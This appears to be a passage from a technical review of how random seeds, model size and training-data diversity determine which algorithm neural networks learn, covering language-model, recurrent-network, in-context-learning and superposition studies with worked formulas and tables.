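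In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in small language models that turn statements into questions. English moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit all the questions in the training data.

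Zhao and colleagues trained a six-layer model from 80 random seeds and tested it on sentences for which the rules give different answers. Most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Changing the mixture of other sentences in the training data changed how often each outcome occurred. A model that scored 0% had consistently applied the wrong rule rather than guessed. Unlike with BERT, the pattern of answers here identifies the rule each run had learned, though not how the network carried it out.

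### How size changes the odds

When the models had three layers instead of six, the scores of the 80 runs clustered around 70%, which suggests that most runs applied neither rule consistently. Adding layers made individual runs more systematic but also increased the differences between runs.

Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of model size in more detail with two arithmetic tasks. In the first, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. The models wrote the answer backwards and received hints about digit positions, which makes longer sums easier. In the second, they trained transformers to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 and tested them on sequences of up to 60, with 250 seeds for each size.

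In the addition task, no run of the smallest models could handle the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers (with eight attention heads in each) or two heads per layer (with six layers). At many sizes above this minimum, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between. The average score at a given size then depends on the proportion of successful runs, p:

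average score = p × average of successful runs + (1 − p) × average of failed runs

Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. If the probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size may therefore see an ability appear abruptly when only its probability has changed. In the addition experiments, both the proportion of successful runs and their average score mostly improved gradually with model size.

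Bigger models were sometimes less likely to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models on the counting task, the average score fell over part of the range before rising again. Successful runs kept improving as width increased, but there were fewer of them. One-layer models were almost perfect at the length they had trained on but failed on longer sequences at every width, which is another case where an architecture rules out an outcome for every seed.

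Strict marking might have produced the two groups, since a single wrong digit made a whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which can change gradually. The runs still formed two groups, more clearly in addition than in counting.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test, researchers restarted only part of one. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models with random numbers. They then continued training from 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions from a dataset called MMLU. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs of the 0.5-billion-weight model scored close to 0%, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 runs of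 the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or higher.

The low-scoring runs had not relearned how to answer in multiple-choice form. This experiment shows that separate groups of outcomes can occur in a practical language model, but it provides little evidence about whether the runs would reason differently about a question. All the layers below the restarted ones also began with identical weights across runs. The arithmetic results are similarly limited, because a run that fails on 40-digit numbers may use a different algorithm from a successful one, or a version of the same algorithm that breaks down on long inputs.

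### Language models trained from scratch

Most of the evidence for stability comes from repeating a language model's entire training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one for each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. The new seeds changed both the starting weights and how training grouped the text into batches.

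Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests varied little between seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were of the 410-million-weight model, and both had spikes in their loss during training. The other runs went through the same phases of training in the same order and, apart from some variation in the largest model, at about the same times. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity identified parts of speech, names and other features of language about equally well for every seed.

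That result does not show that the models stored the information in the same way. Each model had its own classifier, which could find the information in whatever directions that model used, even if another model used quite different ones.

The runs also agreed less on individual questions than their average scores suggest. van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

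κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two tests of school science. If the four answers are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, and κ = 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small cannot answer many of the questions.

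The standard tests were also not designed to distinguish between rival rules. The 100 BERTs were just as stable on their ordinary test, so the PolyPythias results don't conflict with the differences McCoy and colleagues found. Ten seeds may miss rare outcomes. If each run has a 10% chance of learning an unusual rule, the chance that none of the ten learns it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs of each size more closely. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so two models can favour the same token and still make different predictions. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

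divergence = sum over tokens of p · log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to a token. If the first model assigns 90% to "Mary" and 10% to "John", and the second assigns 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.33 bits, even though both rank "Mary" first. The divergence would be zero if the probabilities were identical.

Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, this difference went through four phases:

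1. Until about step 16 of training, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they differed little and hardly changed.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each token is.
3. Between steps 256 and about 2,000, they moved apart sharply as they began to use context.
4. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest stayed about as far apart as they had been at the start.

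The models' predictions of real text kept improving throughout, including in the third phase. Two models can both get closer to the true probabilities while making increasingly different errors, because there is only one set of token frequencies to learn but many partly successful ways to use context.

The fourth phase began at about the time that the attention heads of the induction circuit form. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help to stabilise training, but their only evidence is that the two happen together. The renewed agreement was uneven. Predictions of common words and function words such as "the" became similar across seeds, while those of nouns, verbs and adjectives stayed further apart. For rare tokens, the models ended up less alike than they began.

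The five runs included one of the two that van der Wal and colleagues had singled out at the largest size. Including it should, if anything, have made the largest models look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain why they converged. But a trend seen in models with up to 410 million weights may not continue in models thousands of times larger.

### Recurrent networks compared at three levels

Recurrent networks are small enough for researchers to compare behaviour, internal activity and weights across hundreds of runs. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units for each of three tasks. In one task, a network received two pulses and had to produce a third after waiting as long as the gap between the first two.

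Some networks used the same sequence of internal states to time both intervals. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest delay in the training data, and the second moved the network back to an earlier point. Others used separate sequences, and one of these kept cycling through the same states until the second pulse arrived. Both methods worked on the training intervals. When the second pulse came much later than usual, a network that used the countdown responded before the pulse arrived.

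Turner and colleagues reduced each network's activity to a diagram of its main states and the transitions between them. Four diagrams covered 93% of the 400 networks on the timing task. How common each solution was depended on the type of recurrent architecture. The most common solution in one of the other architectures did not occur in any of the 400 original networks, but some solutions appeared in every architecture. In a fourth task, which required networks to add up evidence while ignoring irrelevant input, all runs found the same kind of solution and differed only in degree.

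In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues looked for the conditions that make runs more alike. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering recent inputs, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights until all reached a similar error.

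They compared behaviour by giving the networks sequences twice as long as those in training, or a delay twice as long in the pulse task, and calculating how much the size of the error varied between runs. To compare dynamics, meaning how the internal activity changes over time, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicted its next state from its recent ones. If A and B are the matrices of these rules for two networks, the distance between them is

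dynamics distance = smallest value of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C

The double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Allowing rotations and reflections means that two networks can count as similar even if they carry out the same process along different directions. For the weights, W₁ and W₂, that connect the units to one another, the researchers allowed only reorderings P:

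weight distance = smallest value of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all reorderings P

Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding input and output channels. In the pulse task, they also lengthened the delay or required a second output. Each change made the runs more alike in their dynamics and in their behaviour on longer sequences, but less alike in their weights.

Huang and Rajan (2026), in a later account with the same title, explain that harder tasks leave fewer ways to succeed and force a network to change more of what it started with. Networks that move further from their random starting points can end up further apart, even if they arrive at similar dynamics. One would expect this pattern if a task narrows down the algorithm but allows many ways of wiring it.

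However, the weight distance may overstate the differences. The networks used tanh, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, except any connection from the unit to itself, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The formula corrects for the order of units but not for these sign flips, so two equivalent networks can appear far apart.

Wider networks agreed more at all three levels. Widening a network normally also makes it rely more on its initial random features, so the researchers held constant how strongly training reshaped the network's internal features to suit the task (the strength of feature learning). They also varied this strength by itself, and tested penalties that push networks towards fewer connections or simpler activity.

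| Change | Behaviour on longer sequences | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties for complexity | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The second row matters most to someone inspecting a network, because networks with more similar activity in training behaved less predictably outside training. Huang and Rajan suggest that strong feature learning fits a network too closely to its training task.

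These measures are averages, so they do not show how many different algorithms the runs learned. A moderate average distance could come from 50 slightly different networks or from two tight groups that are far apart. The behaviour measure also rates two networks as alike if their errors are equally large, even if the errors themselves differ. The results show what makes runs more consistent in general, but not whether the runs in any one setting share an algorithm.

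### What outputs reveal about an algorithm

When two networks give different outputs, the pattern of their answers helps show whether they run different algorithms. A language model that always moves the first auxiliary verb is clearly following a different rule from one that always moves the main auxiliary. But two BERTs that score 20% and 40% on subject-object swaps could have different procedures or different mixtures of the same shortcuts.

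Matching outputs, even on unusual inputs, are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, because networks that apply the same rule can have different internal parts. In Li and colleagues' study, many bracket networks that followed the nesting rule had attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Some of these heads, the constant type, always attended more to such positions. Others, the switching type, attended to them only if the string's final bracket was itself in such a position. Among networks with heads of this general kind, 81% had only the switching type, 9% only the constant type and 8% both.

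Behavioural tests also work only if someone has thought of the right inputs. Researchers could separate counting from nesting because they knew both rules in advance, but someone inspecting a large language model usually doesn't know the candidate rules. Internal evidence from ordinary inputs can help. The barriers between BERTs on ordinary data predicted which models relied on word overlap, and Brown and colleagues separated the same groups by joining networks, without using any unusual sentences. Turner and colleagues could partly predict a recurrent network's type from its activity on the training task, though their classifier confused two types whose activity differed only after the response.

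In the bracket task, networks with heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule. The presence of the heads therefore helped predict how a network would treat unfamiliar strings, even when the heads did not implement the rule. To establish that this prediction was reliable, the researchers needed a large set of networks that they had already tested on unfamiliar strings.

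## Training runs that differ only in the data

The other sentences in the training data affected how often the small language models learned the wrong rule for forming questions. To test how far data can determine the algorithm a model learns, researchers keep the architecture and training settings fixed and change only the examples. Many of these experiments study in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a task from its input without any change to its weights.

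A language model given the prompt "Peru: Lima, Norway: Oslo, Peru:" will probably continue with "Lima". It could recall the capital from training or copy it from earlier in the prompt. If the prompt pairs Peru with an invented name, the two methods give different answers. Small transformers can learn either kind of method, and the variety of their training data strongly affects which one they use.

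### Memorising rules or inferring them

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a network on sequences generated by a fixed, known number of rules. Each rule is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The researchers drew the chains at random before training. Every training sequence came from one of them, and the network had to predict each next state. It almost never saw the same sequence twice, so it could not succeed by remembering sequences, but it could memorise the chains.

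A network can memorise the chains and recognise which one produced the sequence, or it can infer the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either way, it can use how often single states occur or how often one state follows another, which gives four possible algorithms.

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and the training data came from two chains. The "staying" chain repeats the current state 80% of the time. The "backward" chain goes from C to B, from B to A and from A to C 80% of the time. In both, the other two moves have a probability of 10% each. The network now receives a sequence from an unfamiliar chain that mostly runs forward:

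A B C C A B C A B

Under the unfamiliar chain, C comes next with a probability of 80%. A network that infers from pairs counts what followed B earlier:

probability of a state = (times it followed the current state + 1) / (earlier occurrences of the current state + number of states)

C followed B both times, so its probability is (2 + 1)/(2 + 3), or 60%.

A network that memorises and uses pairs calculates how likely each stored chain was to produce the sequence. Seven of the eight moves are equally unlikely under both chains. The move from C to C is eight times as likely under the staying chain, so that chain gets a weight of 8/9 and the backward chain gets 1/9. The probability that B comes next is 8/9 × 80% + 1/9 × 10%, or about 72%, while the probability of C is only 10%.

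| | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Pair inference | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Single-state inference | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Pair memorising | 18% | 72% | 10% |
| Single-state memorising | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The single-state methods do worse here than pair inference because A, B and C each occur three times. Single-state memorising cannot distinguish the stored chains, since both visit all three states equally often in the long run.

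Memorising has the advantage on familiar chains because recognising a chain takes less evidence than estimating its probabilities. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) compares ideal versions of the methods on 128 chains. Pair memorising came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while pair inference needed about 10,000 to perform as well.

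Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart in trained transformers. The first was to shuffle a sequence, which preserves how often each state occurs but destroys the information in pairs of adjacent states, so the predictions should change only if the network uses those pairs. The second, which tested for memorising, was to give the network sequences from unfamiliar chains and check whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly drawn ones.

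### Four phases in one transformer design

Gibson and colleagues then identified the circuits behind the four algorithms. Their transformer had two layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, and the chains had ten states. They varied only the number of chains, from 8 to 1,024. The smaller sets were subsets of the larger ones.

Almost every network began with single-state inference. Networks trained on few chains then switched to single-state memorising, and later gradually to pair memorising. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to pair inference. Gibson and colleagues call these periods algorithmic phases.

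To trace the circuits, the researchers replaced the signal on each connection, one at a time, with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. They then cut all the unimportant connections at once to check that the remaining circuit kept most of the model's performance.

| Phase | How the network summarises the sequence | How it makes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference | The first attention layer averages over all the states | The first MLP converts the average into probabilities and ignores the current state |
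| Single-state memorising | The first attention layer averages over all the states | The two MLPs use the average and the current state to retrieve a stored chain's probabilities |
| Pair inference | The first attention layer adds the previous state to each position | The second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them |
| Pair memorising | The first attention layer adds the previous state to each position, the first MLP encodes each pair, and the second attention layer averages the codes | The second MLP uses the average and the current state to retrieve a stored chain's probabilities |

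Pair inference relies on a version of the induction circuit found in many language models. Pair memorising has a similar first attention layer, but its second layer spreads attention over the whole sequence instead of searching for the current state. A network trained on 32 chains therefore has only half of the induction circuit found in one trained on 1,024, although the two have identical architectures.

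The average that a pair-memorising network computes is called a task vector because it identifies the chain. To test this, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted states according to the first chain's probabilities.

The circuits were clearest in networks trained on 32 and 1,024 chains. In memorising networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the researchers had to keep many more connections to recover the performance, although exchanging task vectors still had the expected effect. The table therefore describes the main computation in each phase better than it describes every individual network.

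### Two thresholds with different causes

Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains never reached pair inference. Networks trained on more did, but Gibson and colleagues estimate that they keep it only above about 7,000 chains. Between these thresholds, a network learns pair inference and later returns to memorising, so to predict which one it uses, an inspector has to know its architecture, its data and how long it trained.

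The lower threshold arises because induction and memorisation compete during training. An induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer as their number grows. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and receives more of the learning signal, so it can become dominant even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

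Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the learning speeds. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced each sequence made memorising easier and raised the threshold tenfold. With 150 chains, the network should therefore learn pair inference under ordinary training but memorise when the induction circuit is slowed, even though the architecture and data are the same.

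The upper threshold appears to come from limited capacity. It is hard to observe directly, because a network that is still inferring might start memorising later. The researchers measured how long pair inference lasted before the training loss fell below the level that inference alone can reach. This time grew roughly as

1 / (upper threshold − number of chains)²

so halving the distance to the threshold makes the phase last about four times as long. Fitting this curve gave the estimate of 7,000. Extrapolating the share of chains that networks had memorised gave about 5,000.

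In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a task vector into probabilities cut the threshold by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs made almost no difference. Retrieving the probabilities of thousands of chains is apparently harder for the network than recognising the chains.

Architecture also shifts the thresholds. When Park and colleagues made their transformer four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before pair inference appeared. They see no reason why a wider network could not run that algorithm, and suggest that it memorises faster. When the chains had two states instead of ten, pair inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. The number of training tasks is therefore not enough to predict which algorithm a new architecture will learn, or which one will emerge from a different kind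 of data.

A model's phase also does not always show which circuit it uses. Gibson and colleagues found that the task-vector mechanism can also infer the probabilities of unfamiliar chains if the vector is large enough and the training data are diverse enough. They forced the second attention layer to average over the whole sequence, which rules out the induction circuit that ordinary training produced. A transformer with about 100 dimensions still went through the usual four phases, including pair inference.

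### Why runs split near a threshold

At the lower threshold of 94 chains, some seeds led to pair inference early in training and others never did. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, had already explained a similar split in a simpler task. They randomly assigned one of two labels to each of K items. They then showed a small transformer 100 labelled items and repeated one of them without its label. The transformer could either memorise the labels of all K items or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label.

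With far fewer than 10,000 items, the network memorised them, and with far more, it learned to copy. Nguyen and Reddy modelled it as two nearly independent sub-circuits whose scores add up:

score for a label = score from the MLP (memory) + score from attention (copying)

Their theory gives the time needed to learn copying as approximately

copying time ≈ n · √(2π) · e^(−β)

where n is the number of labelled items in each sequence and β is the strength with which attention matches identical items before training. In separate experiments, they found that the time an MLP needs to memorise K items grows as K^0.7. The threshold is the value of K at which the two times are equal:

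threshold ∝ n^(1/0.7) · e^(−β/0.7)

The random seed sets β. Because β appears in an exponent, lowering it by 0.1 raises the threshold by about 15%. Near 10,000 items, one network can therefore be just above its threshold while another, trained with a different seed, is just below its own.

In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, the networks learned to copy either fairly quickly or not at all. Intermediate outcomes are rare because the MLP reduces the remaining error as it memorises, which weakens the signal attention learns from, so copying may never appear if it does not appear early.

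The formula also predicts that the threshold rises with sequence length to the power of about 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41, which is good evidence for the theory in this small network. Nguyen and Reddy also showed that limited capacity was not the cause, because the MLP could memorise even the largest sets they tested, which had 50,000 items.

Small regularities in the data can also affect what a model learns. In the original task, labels were random, so sequences usually contained slightly more of one label than the other, and the more common label was slightly more likely to be correct. This gave a weak training signal for attending to the labels. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 of each label in every sequence, many more runs failed to learn copying. Gibson and colleagues found a similar weak signal in the Markov-chain task, where the next state is slightly more likely than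 chance to be the one before the current state.

The assumption that sub-circuits are independent may not hold for larger transformers. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes strategies that cooperate as well as compete. It also reports that in-context learning persisted when the queried item exactly matched its example in the input, so here too a change to the data determined which strategy lasted.

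### Predicting a reversal

If networks switch methods in a regular way, it should be possible to predict when. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the switch without looking at the weights. They trained transformers on three tasks: predicting balls drawn from an urn, fitting a linear rule to examples, and labelling items as in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment. In each task, they varied the number of urns, rules or items and compared the network's predictions with those of an ideal memoriser and an ideal inferrer.

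Their account treats the network as a mixture of the two and weighs accuracy against complexity:

log(weight of memorising / weight of inferring) = γ · t^(1−α) · (loss advantage of memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

Here t is the number of training steps. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs, and adjusted it with an exponent, β (unrelated to the attention strength above). They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

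Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours inference. Memorising has a lower loss on the training tasks, so its advantage builds up with every step and eventually outweighs its complexity. The formula puts the reversal at

t = (extra complexity / (γ · loss advantage))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the extra complexity would quadruple the time. Adding tasks makes memorising more complex, so the reversal comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. In the urn experiments, reversals mostly followed this prediction, but the last two came later than expected.

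The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions across different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes. R² averaged 0.97 for the linear rules (1 would be a perfect fit), and agreement on labels averaged 92%. Wider networks behaved as if complexity mattered less and memorised more, consistent with the results of Park and colleagues.

These fits show that the switch is regular, but they do not establish its cause. A network may also learn a simple method quickly, so the effects of complexity and speed are hard to separate. Gibson and colleagues moved the lower threshold by slowing one circuit without making either method more complex, which suggests that speed sets that threshold. The two accounts also differ on very diverse data. Gibson and colleagues expect inference to last indefinitely above the upper threshold, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly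 towards memorising even at high diversity.

### Sentence structure and grammatical rules

Data can also determine which of two general rules a network learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used the same question task as Zhao and colleagues. A model can form the question by moving the first auxiliary, which is a word-order rule, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is a tree-based rule. They trained a six-layer transformer from 50 seeds on each dataset. The datasets shared the same practice questions, which fitted both rules, and differed only in a second task, in which the model repeated a statement word for word.

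Some statements had a clause embedded between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." In simpler statements, any extra clause came at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." A model can predict the main verb of a simpler statement from the words just before it, but with an embedded clause, it has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject.

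Every run answered all the ordinary test questions correctly, but the runs differed on questions that distinguish the rules. None of the 50 runs learned the tree-based rule when the statements to be repeated had no embedded clauses, but the runs strongly favoured it when all the statements had them. The sentences in the repetition task therefore changed which rule the model applied in the question task.

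When all the statements were simple, the runs did not learn the word-order rule. Their accuracy on the distinguishing questions was about 25%, which Qin and colleagues interpret as guessing. When 1% of the statements had embedded clauses, accuracy fell to 0%, meaning that the runs consistently applied the word-order rule. Replacing 1% of an all-embedded set with simple statements sharply reduced the chance of learning the tree-based rule.

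Mixtures of the two kinds also made training unstable. Some runs swung between high and low accuracy on the distinguishing questions while their ordinary accuracy stayed perfect. Runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100% on those questions. A rule identified in an unstable run might no longer apply a few thousand training steps later.

The number of different sentence structures mattered as well. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 statements with embedded clauses and changed how many distinct structures they had:

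- With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but models applied the tree-based rule only to sentences similar to those they had seen.
- With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable.
- With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the tree-based rule.

As with the Markov chains, models memorised when the training data had little variety and learned a general method when it had a lot. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb should agree with "keys", but a word-order rule matches it to "cabinet". When only 5% of training sentences had embedded clauses, most runs did worse than chance on such sentences. When 50% did, most runs succeeded both on these and on sentences with embedded clauses.

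Qin and colleagues inferred the rules from outputs and did not trace circuits. Their results show that changing the training data can change the rule that a fixed architecture learns. Runs that follow the same rule may still implement it differently, as the bracket networks did.

### Large models trained on overlapping text

The Markov-chain experiments are direct evidence that networks with the same architecture can learn different algorithms. Gibson and colleagues changed only the number of chains in the training data, and the networks developed different circuits. It is less clear how often this happens among large language models, whose training texts overlap heavily. Two such models differ much less in their data than networks trained on 32 and 1,024 chains. They may fall on the same side of most thresholds at which the learned algorithm changes, and differ only in skills for which their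 data are close to a threshold.

Nobody can yet check this by counting, because there is no agreed measure of how many tasks a large body of text contains. Gibson and colleagues counted chains and Qin and colleagues counted sentence structures. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) instead defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces from which the tasks come, and finds that more of it speeds up learning and helps with tasks outside the training distribution. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which counts tasks, the error on test data rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100. These studies agree that variety favours general methods, but a threshold from one cannot be carried over to another, let alone to web text. (How rarely features occur in the data can also affect whether a network stores them in superposition.)

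A large model may also use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that this can happen, because circuits found with different variants of one task can overlap little, and a circuit found with one variant may poorly explain the model's behaviour on another. If so, asking whether two models share a single algorithm for a task may be too simple.

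However, different circuits can reflect the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and Dutta (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and varied how often the input words had appeared in a language model's training data. The circuits they extracted differed, but connections found for one frequency range mostly worked for the others, although one might expect a model to handle common words from memory and rare ones by a general method. In models with more than 70 million weights, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activity between ranges also left the computation intact. Repeated searches within one range returned different circuits too, so some of the variation came from the search method.

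That result concerns different inputs to the same model. To test how data affects a large model's algorithms, researchers would have to train it repeatedly on controlled variants of its text and trace the circuits in each copy. Biderman and colleagues note that most research on circuits neglects what in training caused them. Nguyen and Reddy add that large models may contain many sub-circuits, and that natural tasks often have no clear line between memorising and generalising.

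## Superposition and why some weights are harder to read than others

The variety of the training data can decide which algorithm a network learns. How rarely each feature appears in the data can also affect how easily a researcher can read the trained network. If every neuron stands for one feature, the researcher can examine the neurons one by one. But a network of the same architecture may spread many features over the same few neurons, and then examining each neuron separately doesn't work.

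A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely.

Their toy network receives a list x of feature values. Each value is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

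h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads a feature by measuring how far h points along that feature's direction. The list b holds one constant, called a bias, for each feature. Training minimises the average of

loss = sum over features of importance × (true value − output)²

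In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second, and it fails only when both are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through a version in which each feature is 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. When both features are present, they cancel out, so the expected error is 2p². A network that stores the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an expected error of p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 5%, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

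In the same example, superposition can mislead someone who relies on a linear probe. At p = 5%, the ReLU readout recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, but the best linear readout recovers only 50%, so they could wrongly conclude that the network barely represents either feature.

### Five features in two dimensions

If h has two dimensions and there are five equally important, rare features, the best solution points their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, while all other pairs overlap by −0.81.

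Suppose that only feature A is present, with a value of 1. Before the bias and ReLU, the network computes 1 for A, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative numbers, and a bias of −0.31 removes the overlap with the neighbours but also reduces A to 0.69. Lengthening the directions to 1.20 and changing the bias to −0.45 restores A to 1 and keeps every other output at 0. Weaker values are still reduced, so an input of 0.5 comes back as about 0.28. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained showed the same kind of compromise, with a slight negative bias and lengthened directions.

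The five features can go around the circle in 5! = 120 orders. Rotating or reflecting the pentagon doesn't change how the features overlap, so only 120/10 = 12 arrangements are distinct. If the features are equally common, equally important and independent, all 12 have the same loss.

The arrangements still make different mistakes. The table shows which features two such networks report, using the weights above.

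| Features present | Order A, B, C, D, E | Order A, C, E, B, D |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A and B | A and B | D |
| A and C | B | A and C |

When two neighbours are present, the network detects both but overestimates their values. When two features that are not neighbours are present, they suppress each other and the network outputs the feature between them, which is absent. If each feature appears 5% of the time, only about 2.3% of inputs contain two or more features, so the two networks give matching results on almost all inputs. At a high level they run the same algorithm, but a list of the features one network confuses would be wrong for the other.

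Even two runs with the same order usually have different weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating h and W together leaves every output unchanged. A direction that represents feature A in one network may therefore represent no particular feature in another.

Correlations in the data narrow the choice of arrangement by helping to determine which features interfere. In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together took perpendicular directions if there was room, while features that never occurred together took opposite ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test of this by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), who altered inputs to fool one network and tried the same alterations on another, independently trained network. The success rate rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data increasingly fixed how the features were arranged.

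Training may also miss the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer than the others. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, dropping it and storing the other four as two opposite pairs worked better than the pentagon. But gradient descent had trouble moving from one shape to the other, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

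### How data and loss change the neurons

In the pentagon network, only the output passes through ReLU, so the two hidden numbers are no more meaningful than any other pair of axes. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden layer as well. They gave the network ten features and five hidden neurons, made each feature 75% as important as the one before, and varied only how often the features appeared.

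| How often each feature appears | Neurons with one feature | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2, which share three features |
| 15% | 2 | 3, which share five features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, which share six features |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5, which share eight features |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5, with a different pair for each of the ten features |

When features are common, each neuron represents one of the most important features, and the network doesn't represent the rest. As features become rarer, interference between them matters less, so the network represents more of them and a single neuron can respond to several. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so the table describes the best solutions, though typical ones were often similar.

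The loss function can have the same effect. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply ReLU separately to 100 inputs. With a loss based on squared errors, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread its errors almost evenly across the inputs. Each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

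Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features should share. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it receives:

capacity of feature i = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / sum over all features j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

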